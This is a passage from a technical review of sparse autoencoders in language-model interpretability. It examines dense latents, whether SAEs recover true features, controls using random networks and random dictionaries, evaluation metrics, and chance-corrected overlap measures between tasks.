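*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the general solution for one variable under this penalty. When the penalty is weak, the best offset is the variable's median. If the variable takes its lowest value on more than half of the inputs, the median equals that value, and one latent is enough. If it takes its lowest value less often, there are values on both sides of the median, and the best solution is two latents with opposite directions, each active on at most half of the inputs. A third latent never helps, even if some inputs form a separate cluster of very high values.

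A variable can therefore be represented by a pair of latents even if it is never negative. A token's position in the text is never negative, but the best offset lies in the middle of the range, so one latent fires on later tokens and another on earlier ones. The two densest latents in GPT-2 small behave this way, although Gao and colleagues do not report whether the two latents point in opposite directions.

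On Dorrell's account, even a perfectly trained SAE would have the second latent, so it is not an optimisation failure. But the split into two is still a product of the method, as *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows in a toy model. When latents can be positive or negative, one latent can replace a pair, and the SAE needs only half as many. A count of dense latents may therefore be nearly twice the number of dense variables.

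Dorrell's proof assumes a penalty on the latents' values, but the pairs were found in SAEs that control how many latents are active. In these SAEs, both solutions in the example use about one active latent per input, so the count alone gives little reason to prefer the pair. The pair has an advantage if most values lie near the middle of the range, because the SAE can then leave both latents off on many inputs with little loss of accuracy. The proof also cannot explain the latents that earlier studies found active on more than half of tokens.

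An opposite pair could instead be two unrelated features that share an axis in superposition, as in Shi and colleagues' two-feature example. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model that stored features this way, with cosines of about −0.9998 between them. But Shi and colleagues' features were rare enough to occur together, and so cancel, on only one input in ten thousand, whereas two independent features that each occur on 40% of tokens would occur together on 16% of them. A very dense pair is therefore more likely to represent a single variable, unless the two features exclude each other for some other reason.

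### What the dense latents respond to

A dense direction is easier to accept as part of the network's computation if we know what it does. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* sorts the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, each with its own automatic test. The table gives each class's membership condition and the kind of evidence behind it.

| Class | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
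| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with distance from a text boundary | Correlation |
| Meaningful words | Word type predicts firing with a score above 0.75 | Correlation |
| Principal component | Cosine above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | Geometry |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter | Model weights |
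| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector lies in directions that barely affect token scores | Ablation, for some latents |
| Context-binding | More than 75% of steering flips go the intended way | Steering |

To study the position latents, the researchers ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They measured how far each activation vector extended along a latent's direction, and correlated this with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. Latents that tracked position in the sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, and latents that tracked position in the whole text appeared at all depths. Extra line breaks added only as formatting did not affect the paragraph latents, so these latents seem to track real paragraphs. A model would plausibly track position on every token, since it has to know how far into a sentence it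 is to predict the full stop. But the researchers did not test whether removing these directions made such predictions worse.

Evidence for the meaningful-word latents is weaker. Using 10,000 sentences, the researchers tried to predict whether a latent would fire on a word from the word's part of speech. Single parts of speech did not predict firing well enough, so they combined nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one group of "meaningful words". This group predicted the firing of many dense latents in early layers with a score of about 0.8. For a yes-or-no predictor, the score is the average of its accuracy on tokens where the latent fires and on tokens where it does not, so guessing would give 0.5. The researchers chose the group after seeing the first results, so that choice may account for some of the fit.

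The workshop paper *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* reported that dense latents align with the directions of greatest variance. The later, fuller analysis only partly confirmed this. One opposite pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, but the other dense latents overlap little with even the top five components. The dense latents are therefore more than a copy of the highest-variance directions, which partly answers the worry about the retraining test. It is still unclear what the aligned pair means for the model.

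Dense alphabet latents appear only in the last layer, layer 25. To find alphabet latents, the researchers multiplied each latent's direction by the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final activation vector into a score for every possible next token. This shows which tokens a latent promotes or suppresses. They found 114 alphabet latents in layer 25, 21 of them dense. Because almost nothing comes between layer 25 and the output, the weights are a good guide to what activity along these directions does, but they are less informative about how much the model's predictions depend on it. The 21 make up 20% of the dense latents in that SAE, which implies about 105 dense latents among 16,384. Since each of the 105 fires on more than a tenth of tokens, at least ten of them are active on an average token.

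There is causal evidence for the nullspace latents. Some directions in the final activation vector have almost no effect on token scores when multiplied by the unembedding matrix, and the researchers call the space they form a quasi-nullspace. Only about 0.4% of latents in layer 25 draw much of their input from the ten weakest of these directions, but three quarters of those latents are dense, and these dense ones make up 40% of the dense latents in the SAE.

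A direction in the nullspace has no direct effect on the scores, but it can still affect them through normalisation. Before computing the scores, the model divides the activation vector by its length. Suppose the part that affects the scores has length 3 and the part in the nullspace has length 4. The whole vector then has length 5, so normalisation shrinks the first part to 3/5. Without the nullspace part, its length would be 1 and all the scores would be two thirds larger. This would widen the gaps between tokens' scores and make the prediction more confident. A model could therefore write to the nullspace to make its predictions less confident.

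The researchers tested this by holding the activations along a latent's direction constant and measuring the change in entropy, which is high when the model spreads its prediction over many tokens. Some nullspace latents had a much larger effect than 50 randomly chosen latents. Removing the information carried by one pair, 13748 and 14325, lowered the entropy. This effect mostly vanished when the researchers stopped the normalisation from responding to the change, as the explanation above predicts. Removing other nullspace latents had almost no effect, so this explanation does not cover the whole class.

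Context-binding latents, which appear in the middle layers, stay on for long stretches of text. Within a pair, the active latent often switches when the topic changes, but the topic each latent fires on differs from text to text. In one text, latent 7541 in layer 12 seemed to fire on facts about casinos and its partner on a search for a buyer. In another, they seemed to fire on healthcare and a press conference.

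To test for a causal role, the researchers gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and noted the phrases on which each latent of a pair fired. The model then continued the text, first normally and then with steering, which removed the activity in the pair's subspace and added one latent's direction at twice the strength it had shown in that text. Another language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear. When steering changed the verdict, the change went the intended way 81.5% of the time for one pair and 76.5% for another, compared with about 50% if changes went randomly to either topic.

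They then repeated the judging with phrases from other texts on which the same latents had fired. For the 11 best-performing pairs, "unclear" verdicts rose from 2.4–5.1% to 53–80%. If a latent had a fixed meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, phrases from other texts should have worked almost as well. The researchers suggest that the direction works as a register, marking whichever topic is active in the current text, but they admit that it might instead stand for some abstract property that the judge could not recognise. In either case, steering along the direction changed what the model wrote, so the direction has a real effect even though nobody can give it a fixed label.

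Causal tests thus support two of the six classes, and only some of the latents in those two. The researchers also say they have explained less than half of the dense latents.

### Training SAEs to avoid dense latents

Some researchers would rather prevent dense latents than explain them. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a set of mostly negative results on SAEs. In the main one, a linear probe, which reads one direction in the activations, detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Probes that used about 20 SAE latents fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team moved away from basic SAE research partly because of this result, but it also tried to fix some known faults in SAEs, including dense latents.

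The sparsity penalty in their SAEs counted active latents, so it limited the average density but not how unevenly the firing was spread. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each latent's density. With *pᵢ* for the density of latent *i*, the new penalty has the form

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i \left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where *p₀* sets the density at which the extra term starts to dominate. If *p₀* is 0.1, a latent that fires on 40% of tokens adds 0.4 × 5, or 2.0, to the sum, while four latents at 10% add 4 × 0.1 × 2, or 0.8. A latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens hardly notices the change.

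They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed nearly all the high-density latents and left the densities of the rest largely unchanged. At the same number of active latents, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty but still compared well with two other common SAE designs.

Whether the SAEs became easier to interpret depends on how one weights the latents. Smith and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict how strongly the latent would fire on new text. When every latent counted equally, the average score showed no clear pattern. But a few dense latents hardly affect such an average, even if they do most of the reconstruction. In an extreme case, an SAE would score very well if thousands of its latents each detected one pair of words while a small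 group of uninterpretable latents reconstructed everything else. When Smith and colleagues weighted each latent by its density, the new penalty tended to improve the score. In all the SAEs, denser latents were harder to interpret on average.

These results do not contradict the retraining test. A penalty on density can remove a dense latent without removing the signal behind it, if several narrower latents represent that signal instead. For example, an SAE could replace one latent for late position in a text with separate latents for late position in news stories, in fiction and in code. Dorrell's solution implies that the ordinary penalty does not favor such a split, but the density penalty does. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and say they are unsure whether dense latents should be removed at all.

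*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* presents this part of the work as a separate post, and a commenter there made the same point. If the dense latents are axes of a real dense subspace, splitting them would take the SAE further from the model's own features while raising its interpretability scores. Two replies from the team accepted that this could be happening, and one called the penalty a proof of concept. One could check by measuring how well the penalised SAE reconstructs the dense subspace specifically. If it still reconstructs that subspace well, but with many narrow latents, the penalty has hidden the dense signal rather than removed it.

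### The same subspace with different latents

The retraining test removed all the dense latents' directions at once, so its result applies only to the subspace as a whole. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random weights find the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents.

An SAE may fail to isolate the model's own variables when those variables are dense. Suppose two properties, such as position in the text and the model's uncertainty, each have their own direction and both vary on every token. An SAE could give each property its own pair of latents, or use one pair for their sum and another for their difference. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well and keep about two latents active at a time. If the properties were rare, the first solution would be sparser, because the two would seldom occur together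 and one latent would be enough for either alone. When they are dense, sparsity does much less to favor either solution, and the outcome may depend on the starting weights. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* acknowledges that its latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the model's own variables.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an extreme case in ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B. Massive activations are huge, nearly constant values on a few tokens. They can make one direction account for almost all the variance in a layer, as in GPT-2's middle layer, where it accounts for 97%. An SAE has to reconstruct this direction, but it can do so with one latent or with many that each point partly along it.

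In each model, between 38 and 106 latents were partly aligned with the dominant direction. At most 2.6% of these had a close match in an SAE trained from a different starting point, compared with roughly half of all latents. Different latents almost always reconstructed the direction in each run, even though the direction itself stayed the same. Delisle and Tan did not measure density, and in the Llama models these latents fire almost only on the first token, so this finding is related to the retraining test but does not replicate it. One matching detail is that in Gemma 2 2B, two latents strongly aligned with the dominant direction recurred in every run. These may well be the principal-component pair described above.

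Much of this instability comes from the choice of training objective. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of the latents' values to the SAE objective for GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. A latent's importance here is how much worse the language model predicts text without that latent in the SAE's reconstruction.

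Without the extra penalty, the latents that seemed to matter most were mostly ones that would not reappear in another run. To find out why deleting them did so much damage, Delisle and Tan split each important latent's contribution into a part along the dominant direction and a part perpendicular to it. In four models, deleting only the perpendicular part caused 88% to 100% of the damage. The perpendicular parts of different latents normally seem to cancel when the SAE adds up its latents, so deleting one latent leaves the others unbalanced. A latent can therefore look vital to the language model because of how the SAE builds its reconstruction.

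This problem affects some causal tests more than others. In the entropy experiment, the researchers changed the model's own activations along a direction, without an SAE reconstruction, so cancellation between latents could not have produced the effect. But a different run might have found a slightly different direction in the same subspace. The retraining test establishes that Gemma 2 2B's last layer contains a subspace that gives rise to dense latents. To treat one of those latents as a unit of the model's computation, one would also have to show that its direction recurs across runs, and that changing the activations along it has a specific effect that neighbouring directions in the subspace do not share.

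## Can a method report sparse components in activations that have none?

An SAE returns a sparse code for almost any data, so the code alone is not evidence that the data had sparse parts. In the TopK design that Gao and colleagues used, for example, at most *k* latents are active for any input vector. Simple examples show that even a good reconstruction from a few latents can come from data with no sparse parts.

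An SAE can report sparse components in vectors that point in every direction in a plane equally often. If the SAE has eight evenly spaced directions and one active latent per input, every vector is within 22.5 degrees of one of these directions. The SAE explains 95% of the variance, and each latent fires on one input in eight. With 16 directions, it explains almost 99%, and each latent fires on 6% of inputs. Each latent might well look meaningful, because it responds to a narrow, consistent range of inputs. But turning all the directions by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary, so we learn nothing about the data from these particular directions. Dorrell shows that as a dictionary grows very wide, the optimal solution splits any data in this way, until each ray of data has its own latent.

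The effect is weaker with many dimensions, but it remains. Suppose a vector has 1,000 independent, normally distributed coordinates of equal variance, and each coordinate has one latent for positive values and one for negative values. If a method keeps only the 64 largest latents on each input, each latent fires on 3.2% of inputs, and together they explain about a third of the variance, although every coordinate is nonzero on every input.

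Widening the dictionary helps such data very little, because each new direction covers only a tiny part of a high-dimensional space. A control can therefore compare how quickly the error falls with dictionary width on such data and on real activations. Shi and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on Gaussian (normally distributed) data with the same number of dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. The error scaled as dictionary width to the power of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for the real activations. Ignoring any part of the error that doesn't change with width, doubling the dictionary would reduce the error by about 3% on the Gaussian data and 16% on the real activations.

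GPT-2 small's activations therefore have structure that a dictionary can use and that Gaussian data lacks. That structure might not be a sum of sparse features, because a wider dictionary would also fit clusters or curved surfaces better. If the control matched only the dimension, some of the gap may come from a few high-variance directions, which a Gaussian with the same covariance would also have.

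### When dictionary learning finds the true directions

If the activations really are sums of features, an SAE can recover the features' directions only when the features are rare enough to occur separately, their directions overlap little, and there are enough examples of each feature.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse the case in which at most one feature is usually present. The SAE then sees each direction by itself, and its loss is close to a sum of separate losses, one per feature. For *n* features that each have density *p*, the gap between the two is at most

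$$C\,(np)^2$$

where *C* is the largest squared error on any input and *np* is the average number of features present. If *np* is 0.1, the gap is at most 1% of *C*. If *np* is 20, the bound is 400 times *C*, which is no help at all. Researchers often train SAEs on language models with 100 or more active latents per token, so this guarantee hardly applies to them. Overlap does further damage, because interference makes even the true dictionary reconstruct less accurately.

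Even with very sparse features, the solution may not be unique. Tang and colleagues show an SAE that reached almost zero loss on data with four known feature directions, although none of the SAE's directions matched them. Training can also get stuck. In their smallest example, two features lie at right angles, one latent fires for both, and the other latent never fires. The decoder returns (½, ½) for either feature, and no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the loss.

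Dorrell makes no assumption about how the data arose, and derives a condition that every pair of latents, A and B, in an optimal dictionary must satisfy. After B is shifted to have a mean of 0 and rescaled so that its lowest value is −1, the range of values it takes while A is off must include −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two latents' directions. The same must hold with A and B swapped. If both latents are independent and rare, B still covers its full range while A is off, so any angle is allowed. But if B runs from 0 to 4 with a mean of 2, and never drops below 1 while A is off, its rescaled values while A is off start at −0.5, so the two directions must be at least 60 degrees apart. If they are closer, the SAE can reduce its loss by partly merging the two.

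Features that strongly co-occur cause a related problem, because in an optimal SAE no latent fires only when another does. Suppose one feature marks text in base64 (data written as letters and digits), another marks digits within such text, and their directions are at right angles. On a digit, the usual sparsity penalty would be 2 for two faithful latents with value 1 each, but only 1.41 for one latent that points halfway between the two directions. The penalty therefore favors one latent for base64 digits and another for the rest of base64, each active less often than the broad base64 feature.

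Dense features can also look sparse, because the SAE can include them in its fixed offset. If a feature is present on 80% of inputs, a latent with the opposite direction can cancel the offset on the other 20%. That latent incurs a quarter of the sparsity penalty of one that fires whenever the feature is present. A latent's density can therefore greatly understate the density of the feature it represents.

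In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs recover known features from artificial data. They chose 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each vector from about 20 of them. They trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time. When 20 features are present, projecting the vector onto the direction of one of them gives a signal of about 1, plus interference of roughly 0.45 from the others.

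When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active latents only on average over a batch, matched 3 of the 3,200 feature directions with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, so the directions were recoverable. The failure of the other three designs was not apparent from their explained variance.

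In a second test, densities ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, closer to what researchers find in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. One plausible reason is that rare features have few examples. A feature with a density of 3 in a million occurs only about 1,500 times in 500 million tokens. Dorrell found that real SAEs meet his conditions on the dataset used to train them, but increasingly fail them on less similar datasets.

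### The wrong number of active latents

Korznikov and colleagues knew how many features were present in their artificial data and set L0, the number of active latents, to match. Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. Shi and colleagues report a finding by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that a wrong L0 changes both the latents and how accurately they reconstruct the activations.

If L0 is too low, latents mix features that tend to occur together. Suppose features A and B are equally strong and at right angles, and B is present on half of the inputs that contain A. If a single latent has to reconstruct all of these inputs, its best direction is 0.85 of A plus 0.53 of B. A researcher who ablates this latent, thinking it represents only A, would also remove much of B.

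If L0 is too high, the SAE can use more latents than it needs. For example, it can reconstruct feature A as half of (A + B) plus half of (A − B), where B is another feature, using two latents instead of one. The reconstruction is perfect, but each latent mixes A and B.

Explained variance is a poor guide to the right sparsity setting. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a TopK SAE on a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. Raising *k* from 20 to 100 increased explained variance only from 0.90 to 0.95, but it increased the average cosine between each true feature and its closest latent from 0.64 to 0.83. There may be no single best setting. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin found in a later synthetic test that the L0 that gave the most accurate directions differed from the L0 at which the latents fired on the right inputs.

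### A dense part that no small dictionary captures

So far the data has been either wholly dense or a sum of features. Real activations may contain both. Shi and colleagues describe a model by Engels and colleagues (2025) in which an activation vector *h* is a sparse sum of feature directions *fᵢ* plus a dense part *u*:

$$h = \sum_i a_i f_i + u$$

Only a few of the strengths *aᵢ* are nonzero on any input. The dense part *u* does not stay within any low-dimensional linear subspace, unlike the dense subspace in the retraining test on Gemma 2 2B, which a limited number of frequently active latents could span. If *u* resembles the vector with 1,000 independent coordinates, an SAE will miss most of it and split the rest into latents that look sparse but do not correspond to any features.

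Researchers call the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct its dark matter. Engels and colleagues attribute it to features the SAE has not learned, the dense part, and errors the SAE itself introduces. They fitted a curve to the unexplained share of variance in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with different numbers of latents *n*:

$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

This gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. The curve never falls below 18.6%, however large the dictionary. One would expect such a floor if the activations had a dense part, but it is an extrapolation beyond the measured widths, and other SAE designs might have a lower one.

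Engels and colleagues also used a linear function of the original activation to predict the residual, the vector that an SAE leaves unexplained. On held-out data, the R² (the share of a coordinate's variance that the prediction explains) averaged over coordinates ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across SAEs. They predicted the residual's squared length better, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Tokens that small SAEs reconstructed badly tended to be ones that large SAEs also reconstructed badly.

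The residual is thus far from random noise, but its predictability doesn't show that the activations have a dense part. If an SAE shrank every activation by 10%, the residual would be a tenth of the activation and perfectly predictable. The usual sparsity penalty causes this kind of shrinkage. Features that lie on a curve could also leave a residual, since an SAE has to approximate the curve with many straight directions.

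The size of the residual also doesn't show how much of the network's computation is missing. SAE training rewards reconstructing high-variance directions, whether or not the network uses them. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained partly to preserve the model's output used two. After the first token, replacing the activity along that direction with its value on other inputs barely changed the output.

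### Transformers with random weights

Researchers usually defend a dictionary by pointing out both that it is sparse and that people or language models can describe what its latents respond to. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether latents can be described this way only when the network has been trained. They trained TopK SAEs with *k* = 32 on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of untrained versions. One kind had Pythia's original starting weights, which its developers had published. The other two had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, but one of them kept the trained word embeddings.

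A fourth comparison kept the trained weights but removed the structure of the text by giving the model a new random vector at every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it occurred.

For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description of what made the latent fire, then used the description to judge whether the latent had fired on highlighted tokens in new passages. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the scores for the random-vector control were close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

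The random networks had learned nothing, but their activations still had sparse structure. Any given word is rare in text, and a random network gives each word a fairly consistent vector. If the input is a sparse sum *Dz*, multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, a sum of new directions with the same sparse strengths. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers make data look sparser, though they do not settle which effect matters more. The description score therefore reflected structure in the text but did not measure whether the network had learned anything from it.

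A simple additional measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues recorded how widely each latent's strongest activations spread over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random models, so the random models' latents mostly detected one word or a few. Heap and colleagues take the spread as a rough sign of how abstract a latent is, but it was also high in the random-vector control, so the measure is informative only alongside the description scores.

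### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one control, they froze the decoder directions at random values. In another, they froze the encoder, which largely determines which inputs each latent fires on. In the third, they let the decoder directions move during training but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or higher. The rest of each SAE trained normally.

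The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. The probing columns show how accurately a classifier could detect a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from the best latent or the best five. The editing score is highest when swapping latent values changes one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
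|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The SAEs in the first two rows scored almost the same when a language model used a latent's description to predict whether the latent would fire on a passage. Accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near its initial values. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. This can happen because the vectors furthest along a random direction are often similar to one another, and so are the texts that produced them.

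A random dictionary can do well on the other scores partly because the tests allow a choice of latents. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept. The editing test also trains a mask to select which latents to swap, so the mask may account for some of the success.

However, no single control matched the trained SAE on every score. Korznikov and colleagues' summary reports the best control for each score, which is the random decoder for probing and the decoder near its random start for editing. The random decoder did much worse at reconstruction and editing.

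A decoder kept near its random start can still learn a lot. A direction made of 0.8 of its random start plus 0.6 of some feature satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a latent with a cosine of 0.6 could have learned a great deal about the feature. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the best possible cosine is still about 0.31. Under that limit, explained variance fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68, while one-latent probing was 0.64. High scores therefore do not require directions that closely match features, but this control cannot rule out that they require some learning.

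### Scores that separate trained networks from controls

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They compared trained SAEs with controls in 30 settings across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, with three training runs each. The trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at one-latent probing in 21 and at editing in 20. In two of the three layers, every SAE had an editing score between 0.48 and 0.53, so the editing test could barely distinguish between SAEs there.

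Reconstruction thus separates trained SAEs most reliably, but it also stayed high on artificial data when almost no features had been found. Other scores may not measure what they are meant to. Shi and colleagues describe an audit in which Chanin scored an ideal dictionary made of true feature directions with exact strengths. On one popular score, meant to measure how well an SAE isolates a spurious correlation, the ideal dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

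Tests with a known right answer are better at distinguishing trained networks from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned chess from lists of moves, and checked whether the latents could reconstruct the board. Shi and colleagues give the best score as 0.85, against 0.01 for SAEs on a random transformer of the same design. Linear probes on the trained network reached 0.98, so the SAEs missed some of what it represented. Pieces still on their starting squares can inflate the score. In an early layer with little information about the board, SAEs scored 0.52 with those pieces included and 0.01 without them.

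Another informative test limits how many latents a researcher can edit. Makelov and colleagues (2025) used a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right person's name. They asked whether editing a few latents had the same effect as replacing the activation with one from a sentence with different names. According to Shi and colleagues, SAEs with a random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. A random dictionary can reconstruct almost any change if it can use enough latents, so the limit on edits probably explains why the random decoders did worse.

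A convincing case for sparse components in a language model would combine several of these checks. SAEs trained on a random network would show how much of a score comes from the text. SAEs with random directions would show how much comes from the size of the dictionary, and Gaussian data with the same covariance would show how much comes from variance alone. Training from several random starts would show whether some directions fit the data better than others, which is not the case for vectors spread evenly in a plane. But runs can also agree because of the objective, as they did with Delisle and Tan's extra penalty, and SAEs on a random transformer might agree closely too if they all find the same words.

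The rest of the evidence has to come from interventions. A researcher would use one set of prompts to choose latents and predict the effect of editing them, then test the prediction by making the same edits on new prompts. A few edits should produce the predicted change without altering other behaviour. Editing an equal number of latents chosen in the same way from a random dictionary should not produce that change.

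## How is the sharing of dimensions between tasks measured, and what overlap would chance give?

Researchers measure how much different tasks activate the same dimensions by running the network on a set of inputs for each task, such as a thousand addition problems. They need one rule for deciding which dimensions belong to a task and another for calculating how much two tasks overlap. The same activations can give an overlap close to zero or close to one, depending on these rules.

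### Comparing lists of active dimensions

The simplest method lists the dimensions that are active during each task and compares the lists. The usual score is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of dimensions on both lists by the number on at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If task A activates dimensions 1 to 60 and task B activates dimensions 41 to 100, they share 20 of 100 dimensions, and the index is 0.2.

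A list of active dimensions can cover a single token or a whole task. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares the SAE latents active on the last token of two texts, such as the same Serbian text in Latin and Cyrillic script. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) compares the 32 strongest latents that different language models activate at the same point in a text. These sets have an average overlap of about 0.6, while random sets would have about 0.001.

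Researchers often list a task's dimensions by pooling its tokens and including every dimension that is active at least once, so the list grows with the number of tokens sampled. Suppose a dimension is active on 1% of tokens in every task, independently from token to token. The probability that it is inactive on all 500 tokens sampled from a task is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, so it has a 99.3% chance of being on that task's list and about a 94% chance of being on the lists of ten such tasks. If all of a network's dimensions were like this, the ten tasks would appear to share nearly all of them, although 99% are inactive on a typical token.

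For rarer dimensions, the measured overlap depends heavily on the amount of data. A dimension active on 0.1% of tokens has a 39% chance of appearing in 500 tokens and a 99.3% chance in 5,000. If the dimensions are independent, the expected overlap between two tasks rises from 0.25 to 0.99 with no change in the network. Real latents often fire in bursts, for example many times in one contract and never in the next, which slows this rise but does not prevent it.

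Unequal sample sizes can make two tasks appear to use different dimensions when they don't. If every dimension is active on 1% of tokens in both tasks, about 60% of the dimensions will be active at least once in a sample of 90 tokens, and practically all of them in a sample of 1,800. The overlap between these samples is then about 0.6, whereas two samples of 1,800 would give almost 1.

Pooling also hides differences in frequency. Suppose one latent is active on 50% of task A's tokens and 1% of task B's, and another latent does the reverse. With 500 tokens per task, both latents will almost certainly be on both lists, for an overlap of 1. A weighted version of the index uses the densities instead:

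$$J_w(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i \min(d_i^A,\, d_i^B)}{\sum_i \max(d_i^A,\, d_i^B)}$$

Here *dᵢᴬ* is the density of dimension *i* in task A. The two latents give (0.01 + 0.01)/(0.5 + 0.5), or 0.02.

### The overlap that chance would give

Suppose two tasks each use a fraction *q* of the dimensions, chosen independently. A fraction *q*² is then on both lists, and 2*q* − *q*² is on at least one. With many dimensions, the expected overlap is about

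$$\frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2 - q}$$

| Fraction of dimensions each task uses | Expected overlap |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 |

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) prove the general formula for the overlap expected by chance between two sets with different fractions *p* and *q*, which is *pq*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*. They wanted to know whether two species, such as birds on 28 islands of Vanuatu, occur in the same places more often than chance would predict. They recommend subtracting the expected overlap from the observed one, so that a positive result means the species tend to occur together and a negative one means they tend to occur apart.

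An overlap of 0.82 between two tasks that each use 90% of the dimensions is therefore no evidence that the tasks have anything in common. A small overlap, however, can be far above chance. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) identifies neurons in BERT, an older language model, that help to detect text written by particular AI models. The neuron sets for different AI models have an average overlap of 0.073, about 24 times the 0.003 expected from random sets of the same sizes among BERT's 9,216 neurons, but the sets are mostly different. The sets for two of the AI models, MPT and GPT-2, share 12 neurons and have an overlap of 0.12, which implies about 56 neurons per set. At the average overlap, two sets of that size would share about eight neurons.

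The formula assumes that every dimension is equally likely to be on a list. If 5% of dimensions are active in every task, and each of the others has an independent 5% chance of being active in any given task, then each task uses about 10% of the dimensions. The formula gives an overlap of 0.05 for lists of that size, but the actual overlap would be about 0.37 because the dimensions active in every task are on every list.

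### Fifty latents and nine tasks

The choice of which dimensions to include in the calculation can matter even more. Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, studied two AI models that handle both images and text and send each other arrays of numbers instead of written messages. They trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on messages from nine tasks, including school mathematics, medical questions and programming, but only 50 ever fired. When they pooled the active latents for each task, they found an average overlap of 0.906 across the 36 pairs of tasks, with a range of 0.878 to 0.922.

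The overlap expected by chance should be calculated from only the 50 latents that fire, because a latent that never fires cannot distinguish one task from another. If each task used a random 95% of those 50, the expected overlap would be 0.906. If each task instead used about 48 latents drawn at random from all 4,096, the expected overlap would be 0.006, and 0.906 would look like overwhelming evidence of sharing.

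We should expect nearly all of the 50 latents to appear in every task. The SAE used 16 latents per token, so each of the 50 was active on 32% of tokens on average. Even the smallest tasks had 90 messages with 1,026 token positions each.

The 95% figure is an inference, since Wu and Zhu do not report how many latents each task used. Their reported overlaps of 0.901 and 0.922 also cannot come from two subsets of 50 latents. Such an overlap would be a fraction with a denominator of at most 50, and no such fraction rounds to either value. The published values may be averages over several samples, but Wu and Zhu do not explain the discrepancy.

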